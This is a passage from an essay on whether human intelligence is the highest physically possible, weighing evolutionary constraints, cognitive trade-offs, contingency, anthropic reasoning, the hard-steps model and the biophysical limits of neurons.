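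In *The Wisdom of Nature* (2008), the Oxford researchers Bostrom and Sandberg apply the same reasoning to drugs, genetic changes and other ways of enhancing people. For any proposed enhancement, they ask why humans have not already evolved that way if the change would really be an improvement. They call this the evolutionary optimality challenge. They take it seriously because evolution has built organs that no engineer can match, and because people who alter a complex system without understanding it often make it worse.

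Nick Bostrom and Anders Sandberg accept three kinds of explanation for why evolution has not already produced a proposed enhancement. The first is changed trade-offs, where evolution produced a compromise that suited hunter-gatherers but a different one might suit people now. The second is value discordance, where selection favours whatever leaves the most descendants but people may want something else. The third is evolutionary restrictions, which are obstacles that kept evolution from reaching an improvement at all.

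Bostrom and Sandberg ask which enhancements would benefit people, which is a stricter test than the present question requires. A mutation that made children more intelligent than any human so far, but sterile, would fail their test and still show that greater intelligence is physically possible. Anyone who holds that human intelligence is the maximum must therefore claim that selection produced the most intelligent brain possible, regardless of the other effects, and not just the best overall compromise for a primate on the savannah.

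### What a brain costs

The human brain needs a lot of energy. In adults it makes up about 2% of the body's mass but uses roughly 20% of the body's energy at rest, according to *Neuroscience of Behavior* (2025). *The significance of the subplate for evolution and developmental plasticity* (2013) puts the human share at 20–25%, compared with about 8% for monkeys and apes and 3–4% for most mammals. For an adult who uses 1,600 kilocalories a day at rest, 20% is 320 kilocalories. That is easy to get when food is plentiful, but a forager had to find it every day, even in bad seasons.

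The brain uses a much larger share of the body's energy in children than in adults. The same 2013 work puts it at 87% of resting energy use in newborns and 44% in five-year-olds. Bostrom and Sandberg give 60% for newborns, although both works cite the same 1986 source. The gap may arise because Bostrom and Sandberg's figure is a share of total energy use, not resting energy use. On either figure, most of the energy a newborn uses goes to its brain, and the mother has to supply it.

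A large brain also takes years to grow. *Take it to the limit* (2023) reports that a human newborn's brain is only 28% of the size of its mother's, compared with an average of 43% in other primates. It has to reach about three and a half times its size at birth while the child depends on other people for food and protection. Bostrom and Sandberg suggest that a longer period of growth after birth would reduce the size of a baby's head at birth and the energy it needs around that time. But a child who takes longer to grow up has more time in which to die before having children, and that risk was much greater for foragers than it is now.

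Brain size seems to follow these costs. Bats that hunt in open places need a lot of food and face fairly simple mental tasks, and Bostrom and Sandberg note that they have relatively small brains. *Evolution of cellular architecture and function of the hippocampus* (2025) reports that a line of mice bred for a high resting metabolic rate had greater cognitive ability, although their brains were no larger. Their neurons appeared to be using more energy. In mice, at least, limits on the body's energy use can apparently keep cognitive ability below what a brain of the same size could achieve.

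### Whether the birth canal still explains anything

Textbooks often add that the pelvis limits brain size at birth. In 1960 the anthropologist Sherwood Washburn described what became known as the obstetrical dilemma, in which a large-brained baby needs a wide birth canal but efficient walking on two legs needs a compact pelvis. Bostrom and Sandberg relied on this idea when they listed the birth canal among the constraints on the brain before birth, but part of the idea now looks doubtful.

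It is doubtful that a wider pelvis would make walking take much more energy. *Did energy costs of walking limit the evolution of a larger human birth canal?* (2026) describes simulations of walking with different hip widths. Making the pelvis 20% wider raised the energy used by the muscles that steady the hip by about 10%, but other muscles then did less work, so the whole body used only about 1% more energy. *Testing the limits* (2026) likewise finds that hip widths beyond the normal human range do little harm to walking.

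*There is an obstetrical dilemma* (2023) defends the dilemma by reanalysing earlier measurements, and finds that energy use does rise with hip width, though only weakly. It adds that people whose pelvises were very bad for running probably left few descendants, so a sample of living recreational runners would show little effect. This is a fair point about the samples, but it does not explain why the simulations, which are not confined to living people, also show a small effect.

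However, a wide birth canal has other drawbacks. *The genetic architecture of and evolutionary constraints on the human pelvic form* (2025) analyses 31,115 body scans from UK Biobank, a British health database. People with larger birth canals walked more slowly and had a higher risk of hip osteoarthritis, but less back pain. Narrower canals brought a higher risk of obstructed labour but a lower risk of disorders of the pelvic floor, the muscles that support the organs of the lower abdomen. *Organ Size and Metabolic Rate Co‐Vary with Dimensions of the Obstetric Pelvis* (2026) reports that these dimensions are 25–40% heritable, so selection could have widened the canal if the benefits had outweighed the harm.

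In *Insights into Neanderthal development, childbirth, and locomotion*, Zollikofer, Ponce de León and colleagues (2026) compared fossil Neanderthal pelvises with those of modern humans. The regions that matter for birth were very similar in females of both groups, but those that matter for walking differed. They infer that for several hundred thousand years the main conflict may have been between giving birth and keeping the pelvic floor stable. The inference is tentative because they had only three adult Neanderthals, but it agrees with the scans.

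Other primates also have tight births. Torres-Tamayo, Schlager and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative primate analysis shows that humans are not unique*, measured 29 primate species and found that humans have the tightest fit of any ape, but several small primates have a much tighter one. In squirrel monkeys, the newborn's head has nearly twice the area of the opening in the mother's pelvis. Birth is possible because the ligaments relax and the hip bones separate during labour, which doubles the opening. The tight fit is still dangerous, and in one captive colony 34% of the infants died within 100 days.

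There is good evidence that the birth canal constrains the size of the head at birth, even if walking has little to do with it. But this constraint is unlikely to set a ceiling on intelligence, because the human brain grows mostly after birth, when the pelvis no longer matters, and surgeons can now deliver a baby whose head does not fit.

### Where selection stops

A small calculation shows how drawbacks like these can stop brains from growing over generations. Let x be the amount of resources a lineage devotes to its brains. Suppose the survival benefit is 10√x, so each extra unit helps less than the one before, and the loss from food needs, danger and delay is x. Selection favours the x with the highest net benefit, 10√x − x. The slope of this function is 5/√x − 1, which is zero at x = 25. There the benefit is 50 and the loss is 25, so the net benefit is 25. A mutant with x = 36 would have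 a benefit of 60 and a loss of 36, for a net benefit of only 24, and its descendants would gradually become rarer.

Now suppose food becomes easier to find, so that the loss from x units falls from x to x/2. The slope of the net benefit is then 5/√x − ½, and selection settles at x = 100, where the benefit is 100 and the loss is 50. In general, if each unit causes a loss of c, selection settles at x = 25/c². The same laws about brains hold in both cases. The benefit, 10√x, has no maximum, and an animal with x = 100 was possible even before food became easier to find, but its loss would have equalled its benefit.

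The example shows that a lineage can stop without having reached a ceiling, but not that there is no ceiling. Suppose instead that the benefit rises as 10√x up to x = 25 and then stays at 50, because no brain can do any better. Selection again settles at x = 25, but now halving the cost doesn't change where it settles. We therefore can't tell whether a lineage reached a ceiling just from where it stopped.

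People with larger brains tend to have somewhat higher cognitive ability. Bostrom and Sandberg cite a correlation of about 0.33, and squaring it shows that about 11% of the variation in ability is associated with variation in brain size. This relationship is weak, and some of it may have other causes, such as good nutrition in childhood. But if ability had stopped rising with brain size below the ordinary human range, one would expect no relationship.

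The trade-offs have changed. Food is plentiful in rich countries, and caesarean sections make a large head less dangerous at birth. Bostrom and Sandberg add that the demands on the mind have grown. Hunter-gatherers seem to have needed to count only to five or ten, and nobody needed to read before people invented writing about 5,500 years ago. Being easily distracted by sounds was useful when predators were near, but it makes it harder to concentrate in an exam. In the example, c has fallen and the multiplier 10 may have risen. Doubling the multiplier to 20 would also move the best x from 25 to 100.

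### Selection for descendants

Even with unlimited food, natural selection would not necessarily produce the most intelligent brain possible. A gene spreads if its carriers leave more descendants, so selection favors better problem-solving only to the extent that it leads to more descendants. Bostrom and Sandberg note that in many modern societies people with higher IQ scores have fewer children. Contraception is their clearest example of value discordance, a mismatch between what evolution favors and what people value, since people value it because it lets them have sex without reproducing.

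They use mathematical ability to show what this answer requires. If more of it would be good for people but would have reduced the number of their descendants, that explains why natural selection did not favor it. But a careful person should still ask how it would have reduced that number, because the cause might be a serious illness. This caution makes sense for someone thinking of taking a drug. It has less force when the question is only what is possible, because even a dangerous way of being more intelligent than any human would show that human intelligence is not the highest physically possible.

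Selection may not have acted very directly on intelligence. González-Forero and Gómez-Robles describe a mathematical model in which large brains evolve as a by-product of selection on fertility. Females in the model divide their energy between the brain, reproductive tissue and the rest of the body. The brain acquires skills that bring in energy, and fertility depends on the number of mature follicles in the ovaries. The model reproduces many features of how brain and body size evolved and developed in six human and prehuman species.

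This result depends partly on the model's assumptions. Every individual has the same chance of survival at every age, so a clever animal cannot live longer by avoiding predators. González-Forero and Gómez-Robles call these assumptions strong and intend them as a first step. But if the by-product explanation is right, the size of the human brain reflects what made ancestral females fertile, and it would be a coincidence if intelligence also peaked at that size.

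### What evolution could not reach

Some improvements would have raised fitness but could not have evolved. Bostrom and Sandberg point out that DNA codes for proteins, which work in water with fairly weak chemical forces. Adding two carbon atoms to a diamond surface takes about 20 times the energy that cells get from splitting a molecule of ATP, their usual fuel. This is why no animal has diamond teeth, though they would be useful, and for similar reasons none has a high-performance silicon chip in its head.

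Bostrom and Sandberg warn against using this answer too freely, because evolution might have achieved the same effect by other means. Evolution's inability to make silicon chips, for example, does not explain why it failed to produce a more intelligent brain out of neurons, if one is possible.

Evolution can also get stuck at a local maximum. One proposed example is the appendix, which easily becomes infected. Removing it altogether would probably have helped our ancestors, but a smaller appendix is more prone to infection than a larger one. Each small step towards losing it would have made matters worse, so it stayed. A brain could be in the same position if a better layout required several changes at once and each one was harmful by itself.

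Development also limits what can evolve. In the theory behind the brain model, development links traits, so evolution cannot move freely among all combinations of them. It stops at the fittest combination along the path that development allows, which may be much less fit than the best combination nearby. A change in development could then allow fitter combinations to evolve, even if what selection favours stays the same.

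Finally, natural selection takes time to spread a beneficial gene variant. If each copy of the variant raises fitness by a small fraction s, the ratio of the variant to its alternative grows by a factor of about eˢ per generation. To spread from 0.01% of the population to 50%, the variant must go from a ratio of 1:9,999 to 1:1, which takes ln(9,999)/s, or about 9.2/s, generations. An advantage of 0.1% therefore needs 9,200 generations, or 230,000 years at 25 years each. An advantage of 10% needs 92 generations, or 2,300 years. Bostrom and Sandberg give the same figures for a mutation they describe as recessive, but a mutation that helped only people with two copies would spread far more slowly.

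Only about 220 generations have passed since the invention of writing. In that time, a genetic variant with a 0.1% reproductive advantage in a literate society would have spread from 1 in 10,000 people to about 1.25 in 10,000. If some possible version of the human brain is much better suited to reading and mathematics, selection has had little time to produce it.

### The least intelligent species that could do it

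In *Science AMA series*, a question-and-answer session on Reddit, Bostrom (2014) concludes from this sort of reasoning that humans are "the stupidest possible biological species capable of starting a technological civilization". He says that humans filled this niche because they got there first, and that they are not optimally adapted to it.

If intelligence rose slowly in some lineage and civilization followed soon after it passed a threshold, the species that started civilization would be barely above that threshold, just as the water in a slowly filling bath is barely above the rim when it first spills. Human timing fits this fairly well, since people run a technological civilization with essentially the brains of foragers. Brains tripled in size over the last four million years, and at that average pace they would have grown by only about 0.15% in the 5,500 years since the invention of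 writing.

But the comparison assumes that intelligence was the last requirement for civilization to be met. *Homo sapiens* is roughly 300,000 years old and started farming only about 12,000 years ago. If people were intelligent enough for civilization throughout that period but lacked a stable climate, dense populations or accumulated know-how, they may have been well above the threshold when it began. "Stupidest possible" is also a claim about all possible species, and humans are the only species known to have started a civilization. A less intelligent species might have done so with better luck or more time.

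More importantly, even if humans are only just intelligent enough to start a civilization, it does not follow that a more intelligent species is possible. In the world with three possible brains, scoring 0, 1 and 2, civilization might require a score of 2. Humans would then be both the least intelligent species able to start a civilization and the most intelligent species possible. Their recent arrival is a reason to doubt that selection has adapted them to their present way of life, but showing that greater intelligence is possible requires evidence about brains.

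The differences among living people that Carlsmith cites provide some evidence that natural selection did not maximize intelligence, but little evidence about the best human brains. The genetics of these differences provides stronger evidence. Geneticists who compare the DNA of large numbers of people find that inherited differences in test scores come from a great many variants, each with a tiny effect, and nobody has more than a fraction of the favourable ones.

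Suppose, as a simplified model, that there are n such variants, that each person independently has each one with probability ½, and that each variant adds one point to a person's score. The average score is n/2 and the standard deviation, a measure of spread, is √n/2. Someone with all n variants would score n/2 points above average, which is √n standard deviations. With n = 1,000, that is about 32 standard deviations, while the highest scorer among eight billion people would be only a little over 6 above average. The best combination of existing variants would therefore score far higher than anyone who has ever lived.

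The figure of 32 cannot be taken literally, because the model assumes that genetic effects keep adding up far outside the observed range, where they may well level off or interfere with one another. It is also unclear what a test score so far above the human range would mean. Still, by accumulating small genetic effects, breeders have raised the weight of chickens and the milk yield of cows well beyond anything in the original stock. Given this evidence, humans could be at the maximum only if combining more favourable variants stopped raising intelligence at almost exactly the level that the genetically luckiest people have already reached.

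Chickens bred to grow fast often have bad legs and weak hearts. Similarly, genetic variants that raise test scores may have remained uncommon because they cause other harm.

### Trade-offs within the mind

In 2011, the psychologists Thomas Hills and Ralph Hertwig asked why people are not smarter already, given that some ways of improving memory look biologically simple. Geneticists have made mice with better memories by increasing the activity of one kind of receptor in the brain, yet Hills and Hertwig knew of no wild population with the same change. They answered that having more of a mental capacity is often worse. Later work found that the mice were also more sensitive to pain, which fits this answer.

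One of their trade-offs arises within a single task. Anyone searching for something, whether berries or an idea, has to decide when to give up on one place and try another. Suppose a searcher finds a total of F(t) = 1 − e^(−0.6t) after t seconds in one place, and takes T = 5 seconds to move to a new one. The overall rate of success, F(t)/(t + T), is highest when the searcher leaves after about 2.9 seconds, at about 0.104 per second. Someone who could concentrate for longer, and stayed for 10 seconds, would find more in each place, but their overall rate would be over a third lower.

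Hills and Hertwig think this is why drugs that sharpen attention have uneven effects. In one study, the stimulant modafinil improved the performance of people with lower IQ scores but not of those with higher ones. In another, amphetamines helped people who had been doing badly on a word-association task and hindered those who had been doing well.

Abilities can also trade off against each other. Hills and Hertwig describe Solomon Shereshevskii, whose memory seemed to have no limits, but he complained that he could not remember faces because he noticed every change of expression. People with a large working memory, which holds what they are currently thinking about, often fail to notice their own name in a conversation they are ignoring. Savants combine extraordinary skill in one area with poor performance in others.

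A simple example shows why selection would stop at a balance between two abilities. Suppose a brain has 50 units of some resource to divide between abilities A and B, and performance at each is the square root of the units it receives. An even split gives a total of 5 + 5 = 10. Moving 11 units from B to A raises A to 6 but lowers B to about 3.7, so the total falls to about 9.7. Hills and Hertwig conclude that a mind with better abilities in every area is conceivable but, on evolutionary grounds, extremely unlikely. They do not claim that the human mind is optimal or beyond improvement.

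This is good evidence against the idea that a pill could easily make healthy people more intelligent all round. Whether it also suggests that human intelligence is the physical maximum depends on what causes each trade-off. A and B trade off because the budget is limited to 50 units. A brain with 100 units could give 50 to each ability and reach about 7.1 at both, making it better at both. It would still face a trade-off, but at a higher level. Showing that no physical system can have the larger budget would take a separate argument.

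The search problem is different, because any searcher would face it, whatever it was made of. A computer that stayed too long in one place would waste time just as a person does. But the best time to leave does not limit how well a searcher can do, because a system that moved its attention faster would have a higher rate of success. If moving between places took 1 second instead of 5, the best time to leave would be about 1.5 seconds, and the rate of success would more than double, to about 0.24.

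The examples of Shereshevskii and the savants are harder to assess. Remembering every detail may make it harder for any mind to notice what is important, or only for a brain that uses the same cells for both tasks. Writing details in a notebook partly avoids the problem, because the brain can then forget them. This suggests that at least some of the conflict comes from the brain's design, though consulting a notebook is much slower than remembering.

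Hills and Hertwig explain why small changes to a human brain tend to help less than hoped, as one would expect near a local maximum. More energy, cells or speed would ease many of the trade-offs they describe. Whether a brain made of neurons could have these depends on how large it can grow before wiring and heat limit it.

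## Whether the accidents of evolution make a human maximum more or less likely

Trade-offs help explain where natural selection stops, but accidents determined which lineages it could act on. In *The Evolution of Life on the Earth*, the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould describes humans as the outcome of a long chain of events that could easily have gone differently and left the planet without conscious beings. The small, rare ancestors of the vertebrates happened to survive the early spread of animal life about 530 million years ago. Later, one unpromising group of fish had fin bones strong enough to bear weight on land. An asteroid or comet impact 65 million years ago ended the dinosaurs' dominance, after mammals had been insignificant for 100 million years. A few million years ago, a small lineage of African primates began to walk upright.

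In his 1989 book *Wonderful Life*, Gould imagined rewinding the history of life like a tape and playing it again from an early point. He called the chance that anything like human intelligence would appear again "vanishingly small". In Bayesian Spectacles' *Replaying the Tape of Life*, the psychologist Eric-Jan Wagenmakers notes that a determinist would expect an identical start to give an identical result every time. The thought experiment still works if each replay starts slightly differently, because Gould claims that tiny differences grow into enormous ones.

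The contingency objection, which takes this history as its premise, is that if human intelligence came from an unrepeatable run of accidents, we can learn nothing from it about what else matter could do. Gould made a similar point about life in general in the PBS interview *Stephen Jay Gould*. Because all life on Earth seems to have one origin, he thought it gave "no insight whatsoever" into whether life has to be organised the way it is. A critic could say the same about minds.

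The objection conflates two questions: how hard it is for evolution to reach human-level intelligence, and how much lies above that level. Even if evolution reached the human level by luck, higher levels may or may not be possible. The laws of physics determine which physical configurations are possible, and accidents determined which of those have existed on Earth. For example, no animal has diamond teeth, but we can establish that diamond is harder than any tooth without observing a second history of life.

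The objection does show that we can't infer from evolution reaching the human level that it would easily reach a higher one. But this doesn't support a human maximum, and it weakens the best argument for one, which was that selection would already have produced greater intelligence if it were possible and useful. That argument depends on selection being reliable. If an asteroid narrowly missing Earth could have prevented human intelligence, some other accident could have prevented a greater intelligence from evolving.

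Gould's account of complexity also suggests that a human maximum is less likely. He thinks life began next to a "left wall", the least complexity a living thing can have, so it could spread only towards greater complexity. Most life stayed bacterial, but occasionally a lineage became more complex. In a process like this, the most complex species at any time is just the one that has moved furthest from the wall so far. Gould describes no upper limit, though there may be one that he had no reason to discuss. Complexity is not the same as intelligence, but on his account humans would be at such a limit only by a further coincidence.

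### What every observer would find

Human-level intelligence may be very hard to evolve even though it evolved on Earth. Shulman and Bostrom (2012) explain why in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* by comparing two hypotheses. Under Non-hard Intelligence, small improvements lead smoothly from simple nervous systems to human-level brains, and most planets with life get there. Under Hard Intelligence, getting there takes extraordinary luck, and only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life succeeds. Under either hypothesis, every species that evolves far enough to ask the question will find that intelligence evolved on its own planet. This is an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because only some situations contain observers.

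Philosophers disagree about how to correct for the bias. Suppose God tosses a fair coin and creates one person in each of rooms 1 to 10 if it lands heads, or in each of rooms 1 to 1,000 if it lands tails. You find yourself in one of the first ten rooms. Under the self-sampling assumption, you should reason as if you were randomly selected from all the observers of the relevant kind. If the coin landed heads, everyone is in the first ten rooms, but if it landed tails, only 1% of people are. The probability of heads is therefore 1/(1 + 0.01), or about 99%.

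Under the self-indication assumption, your existence is also evidence for hypotheses with more observers. Before you look at the room number, tails is 100 times as likely as heads, because it creates 100 times as many people. The room number favours heads by the same factor, so the two end up equally likely.

Under the first rule alone, our existence is not evidence for or against Hard Intelligence, since all evolved observers come from planets where intelligence evolved. Adding the second rule favours Non-hard Intelligence by a factor of about 10¹⁰⁰⁰, because that hypothesis implies far more observers like us. Shulman and Bostrom point out that this would outweigh biological evidence that favoured Hard Intelligence by a trillion trillion to one. Some people will see that as a reason to distrust the second rule. The rule also makes it certain that the world contains infinitely many observers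 like us, if that idea starts with any probability above zero.

Whichever rule is right, the selection effect guarantees only that observers are intelligent enough to wonder about their origins, not that they are anywhere near the most intelligent beings possible.

### Octopuses, crows and elephants

A species that asks about its origins will inevitably find that its own lineage became intelligent, but it need not find other intelligent lineages. This selection effect therefore doesn't bias the evidence from other clever animals. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny worm-like creature that lived at least 560 million years ago, yet octopuses evolved large nervous systems, good memories and the use of tools. The ancestors of crows split from ours about 300 million years ago, and those of elephants about 100 million years ago. A crow named Betty, without training, bent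 a straight wire into a hook to pull a bucket of food out of a tube.

Shulman and Bostrom conclude that getting from a very simple nervous system to a fairly clever animal is probably not extremely hard. But they caution that clever animals all inherited nervous systems from the same ancestor, which may have been the lucky part. An octopus brain may also work in a way that cannot develop into anything like a human mind, just as a chess program cannot easily be adapted to other tasks. The lucky step may instead have come later, between the level of a crow and that of a person. In slides, Shulman leaves open whether human-level intelligence evolves easily, whether it was a hard step from the level of a chimpanzee or crow, or whether the common ancestor had an unusually extensible brain.

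Convergent evolution, in which separate lineages arrive at similar abilities, could suggest a ceiling on intelligence if many lineages had reached the same level and stopped. A review that Shulman and Bostrom cite rates elephants as comparable to the non-human great apes. But one lineage of apes went on to become human, so that level was not a ceiling. No distant lineage has reached the human level and stopped, so there is no such pattern to suggest a ceiling there.

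### The hard-steps model

Another clue is how long intelligence took to evolve. The Earth formed about 4.5 billion years ago and will probably become too hot for complex life in another billion years or so. In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter noticed that intelligence had taken about as long to evolve as the planet would stay habitable, to within a factor of about two. He saw no reason for the two timescales to be related, so the typical time for intelligence to evolve was probably either much shorter than the habitable period or much longer. If it were much shorter, we should expect to find ourselves on a younger Earth. If it were much longer, most planets would become uninhabitable before intelligence evolved, and on the few where it did evolve, it would tend to appear late. Carter preferred the second explanation.

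He proposed that the path to humans contained a few "hard steps", necessary transitions that would each take longer, on average, than a planet stays habitable. Watson (2025), in *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions*, gives the basic result. Among the rare planets that complete all n steps within a habitable period t_h, the average time at which step m happens is

m × t_h / (n + 1).

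The steps tend to be evenly spaced however unlikely each one is. Robin Hanson, an economist whom Shulman and Bostrom quote, explains this with a burglar who has one hour to pick five locks by trial and error. The locks would take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours on average, so hardly anyone succeeds. But in the runs that do succeed, the three hardest locks each take roughly a quarter of an hour, because a burglar who spent longer on any of them would have failed. Even a lock that would normally take a million years would take about as long as the other hard locks in those runs.

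The model also limits the number of hard steps. Suppose humans arrived 80% of the way through the habitable period. With n hard steps, a planet that completes them all has a 0.8ⁿ chance of finishing this early. That is 21% for seven steps but about two in ten billion for a hundred, so selection effects can't have hidden hundreds of extremely improbable steps. Shulman and Bostrom also infer that probably at most one hard step has occurred in the 6 million years since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. If there were five steps and the last was the origin of humans, the chance that another fell within the same 6 million years is about 4 × 6/4,500, or 0.5%.

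Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2025), in *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life*, propose that there may have been no hard steps. They consider five popular candidates: the origins of life, oxygen-producing photosynthesis, complex cells, animals and *Homo sapiens*. Each seems to have happened only once, which is the main reason for thinking it improbable. But an event can look unique because the other examples died out. Biologists long thought that complex cells had acquired the photosynthetic structures of plants and algae from bacteria only once, more than a billion years ago. Then they recognised that the ancestors of an amoeba called *Paulinella* had acquired similar structures independently, about 100 million years ago. Only three such species are known, and if a group that small had died out a billion years ago, we would probably not know it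 had existed.

The first lineage to evolve a trait may also prevent others from evolving it by occupying the available niches. Mills and colleagues suggest that humans may have done this, perhaps by driving Neanderthals to extinction.

Mills and colleagues explain the late arrival of humans by the slow transformation of the planet. People can live permanently only where oxygen is at least 53–59% of today's atmospheric level, and the air has reliably contained that much for only about the last 400 million years, or 9% of the Earth's history. Open fires need about 88% of today's level. On this view, Carter was wrong to think that nothing could have delayed an otherwise likely event. They present this as a testable alternative to the hard-steps model and do not claim to have refuted that model.

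Watson accepts that such delays matter but still thinks there were hard steps. If the delays after earlier steps add up to D, the average time of the last step becomes (n × t_h + D)/(n + 1). Humans appeared 4.56 billion years into a habitable period of 5.7 billion years, which gives n = 4 in the original formula. With D = 1.5 billion years, n falls to about 2.7, so there would be two or three hard steps, including the origin of humans. Watson expects atmospheres made rich in oxygen by photosynthesis to be very rare on other planets, but if there are no hard steps, they should be common on planets that have life and have long been habitable.

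These arguments help explain why nothing more intelligent than humans has evolved on Earth, though they don't show how much intelligence is physically possible. If Watson is right, another hard step may separate humans from more intelligent animals, and evolution would not yet have passed it on most planets with observers. If Mills and colleagues are right, evolution has had only the last tenth of Earth's history to produce large-brained animals that breathe air. In both cases, one would expect to find no species more intelligent than humans, even if physics allows one.

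### From "no special reason" to "improbable"

The cautious form of the argument is that there is no special reason to think humans are the maximum. The claim that a human maximum is improbable is stronger. Suppose there are 1,000 possible designs for a mind, including the human brain, and we have no evidence about which is best. Under the principle of indifference, possibilities get equal probabilities when no evidence distinguishes them, so the human brain has a 0.1% chance of being the best design.

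But the answer depends on how one counts. Listing just two possibilities, that the human brain is the best and that something else is, gives 50%. Separating human brains, other brains made of neurons, and everything else gives a third. The answer also depends on how finely one divides the designs. If 500 variants of the human brain count separately and the other 999 designs are not subdivided, human brains make up 500 of the 1,499 designs, or about 33%. Dividing everything equally finely would avoid the oddest of these results, but there is no standard unit for counting designs.

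A more serious problem is that evolved brains are not random draws. Suppose mutation has produced k of the 1,000 designs at random and selection has kept the most intelligent of them. The chance that the survivor is the best of all 1,000 is k/1,000, which is again 0.1% if k is 1 but 90% if k is 900.

Evolution has produced almost none of the possible genomes. Shulman and Bostrom mention a very rough estimate that between 10³⁰ and 10⁴⁰ creatures have ever lived. A genome as long as ours has about 3 billion positions, each with one of four letters, so there are about 10 to the power of 1.8 billion possible sequences. Most of them would not produce a living thing, but even of those that would, only a minute fraction can ever have existed.

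However, evolution can find the best design without testing every one if improvements build on one another. Suppose intelligence depends on 100 traits that an animal either has or lacks, and each trait helps regardless of the others. There are about 10³⁰ combinations, yet a lineage could reach the best one in at most 100 single changes. If some traits help only in combination with certain others, the lineage may stop far below the best combination. The probability of a human maximum therefore depends on whether successive improvements can lead to the best possible brain and on how consistently selection favoured intelligence. The trade-offs and the selection for descendants already discussed suggest that selection favoured it inconsistently, and Gould's accidents make the search look even more erratic. These facts make a human maximum improbable, but the number of possible designs alone does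 not.

In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, the AI researcher Toby Walsh (2016) agrees that nothing suggests humans are at or near a limit, but he sees just as little reason to think that the limits must lie far above us. Some limits come directly from physics, but others may emerge from complexity itself. He compares these to Dunbar's number, an observed correlation between brain size and group size in primates that suggests people can maintain only 100 to 250 stable relationships. Walsh still expected machines to surpass humans within 30 or 40 years, so he was not defending a human maximum.

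In *The Singularity May Be Near*, a point-by-point reply to Walsh, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2017) accepts that limits exist but says they "may be far beyond our capacity to get to them in practice", and he regards the matter as open. This hardly answers Walsh, who could agree that the limits may be far away but denied that we have much reason to think they must be.

Walsh's symmetry weakens the claim that there is enormous room above humans. It does much less to weaken the claim that there is some room, which requires only a limit slightly above the human level. A limit exactly at our level could still be fairly probable, even though it is a single point and a higher limit could lie anywhere in a wide range, if intelligence has a maximum that a mind can fully reach. Yampolskiy notes that computer scientists have completely solved the board game draughts (checkers), so no player,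 however intelligent, could improve on perfect play. If intelligence in general were like this, one would still need evidence that humans had reached the maximum, and people never played draughts perfectly.

### Whether a path leads upward

A critic may grant that more intelligent minds are possible but doubt that any gradual path leads to them. Human brains would then be a local maximum. Shulman and Bostrom describe one way this could happen. Suppose several kinds of early nervous system were possible and only some could eventually support very high intelligence. Whichever appeared first might fill the available niches and keep the others from evolving. Humans could then have the best version of an inferior kind of brain.

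Chalmers considers a similar worry, that designers who improve on the human mind in small steps (hill-climbing) could get stuck at a point where no small change helps. He thinks this is less likely because intelligence can vary in an enormous number of dimensions. Suppose there are 20 ways to alter a mind slightly, each with an independent 1% chance of making it more intelligent. The chance that none of them helps is 0.99²⁰, or about 82%, so getting stuck is likely. With 1,000 ways, it falls to 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000. The reply is good if the chances are independent, but one shared obstacle, such as a fixed supply of energy, could block all 1,000 changes at once.

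His other reply is that designers can see a promising region some distance away and go straight to it rather than taking small steps, which he calls "hill-leaping". Engineers did this when they replaced propellers with jet engines, since no series of small changes turns one into the other. Natural selection cannot do it, because each generation has to survive. Chalmers allows that there may be regions that neither climbing nor leaping can reach. But if such a region contained a more intelligent configuration, humans would still not be the global maximum.

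Chalmers remarks that it would be surprising if evolution had recently reached an upper bound. This has some force, since human history is short compared with that of animals. But the selection effect makes it less surprising. Only a sufficiently intelligent species can ask whether its intelligence is the highest possible, and one that asks soon after reaching that level will find that its intelligence is recent, whether or not it is at the upper bound.

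A better version compares the least intelligence a species needs to ask the question with the most that physics allows. Humans are somewhere between these two levels. If Bostrom is right that people are barely intelligent enough to have started a technological civilization, they are probably not far above the lower level. They could then be near the upper level only if the two are close together. The imaginary world with only three brains showed that this is possible, but the lower level depends on what language and science require and the upper on what matter can do, so without some link between them it would be a coincidence if they were nearly the same. This reasoning is weaker if the last hard step was a large jump that carried humans well past the lower level.

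Much of the criticism of superintelligence concerns how quickly anyone could reach higher intelligence, which is a separate question from whether it is possible. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) argues against the idea that self-improving machines will rapidly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He argues that good ideas become harder to find. For example, engineers kept doubling the number of transistors on a chip between 1971 and 2014, but by the end each doubling took about 18 times as much research effort. Bottlenecks also slow progress. If nine-tenths of a program's running time can shrink to almost nothing but the rest cannot shrink at all, the program becomes at most ten times faster.

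Thorstad disputes the rate of growth, not the possibility of greater intelligence, and he says that his reasons do not make such rapid growth physically impossible. Diminishing returns can likewise slow progress without stopping it at the human level. Walsh imagines a system in which each improvement is half as large as the one before. If it starts at the human level, which we can call 1, and first gains ½, it then gains ¼, ⅛ and so on, and its progress almost stops as it approaches 2, twice the human level.

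## Limits on brains made of neurons

The material of the brain might limit intelligence more strictly than diminishing returns do. *Biological limits to information processing in the human brain* (Cochrane, Winter and Hardwick, 1995) argues that humans may be "near the pinnacle of achievable intelligence using current cellular carbon technology". This claim covers only brains made of living cells, and would extend to all physically possible intelligence only if the reasons behind it also apply to other materials.

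A neuron is a cell that sends electrical pulses down a long fibre, the axon, which ends at synapses, its contact points with other neurons. A more powerful brain might have more neurons, pack them more tightly or run them faster, but each of these changes makes something else worse.

### Longer wires and slower signals

Extra neurons are of little use unless they connect to the others. If each of U units has its own fibre to every other unit, there are U(U − 1) fibres. A thousand units need 999,000 fibres and ten thousand need about 100 million, so ten times as many units need about a hundred times as many fibres. No large brain is wired this way. Hofman (2014), in *Evolution of the human brain*, estimates that each module of the human cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, connects directly to about a thousand others, and that a signal between two modules crosses about two synapses.

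Brains economize on wiring, but it still takes up a greater share of larger brains. White matter, which consists of long-distance axons, makes up 9% of the brain in pygmy marmosets and about 35% in humans.

Longer axons also mean longer delays. Cochrane and his co-authors give a signal speed of about 10 metres per second for axons with myelin, a fatty insulation, and about 1 metre per second for axons without it. A signal therefore takes 10 milliseconds to travel 10 centimetres with myelin and 100 without, and each chemical synapse adds about 2 milliseconds. There is some evidence that such delays affect thinking. Scientific American's *The Physical Limits to Genius* describes a 2009 comparison of 29 healthy people, in which those with the fastest and most direct communication between brain areas had the best working memory. The sample was small, and the study found only a correlation.

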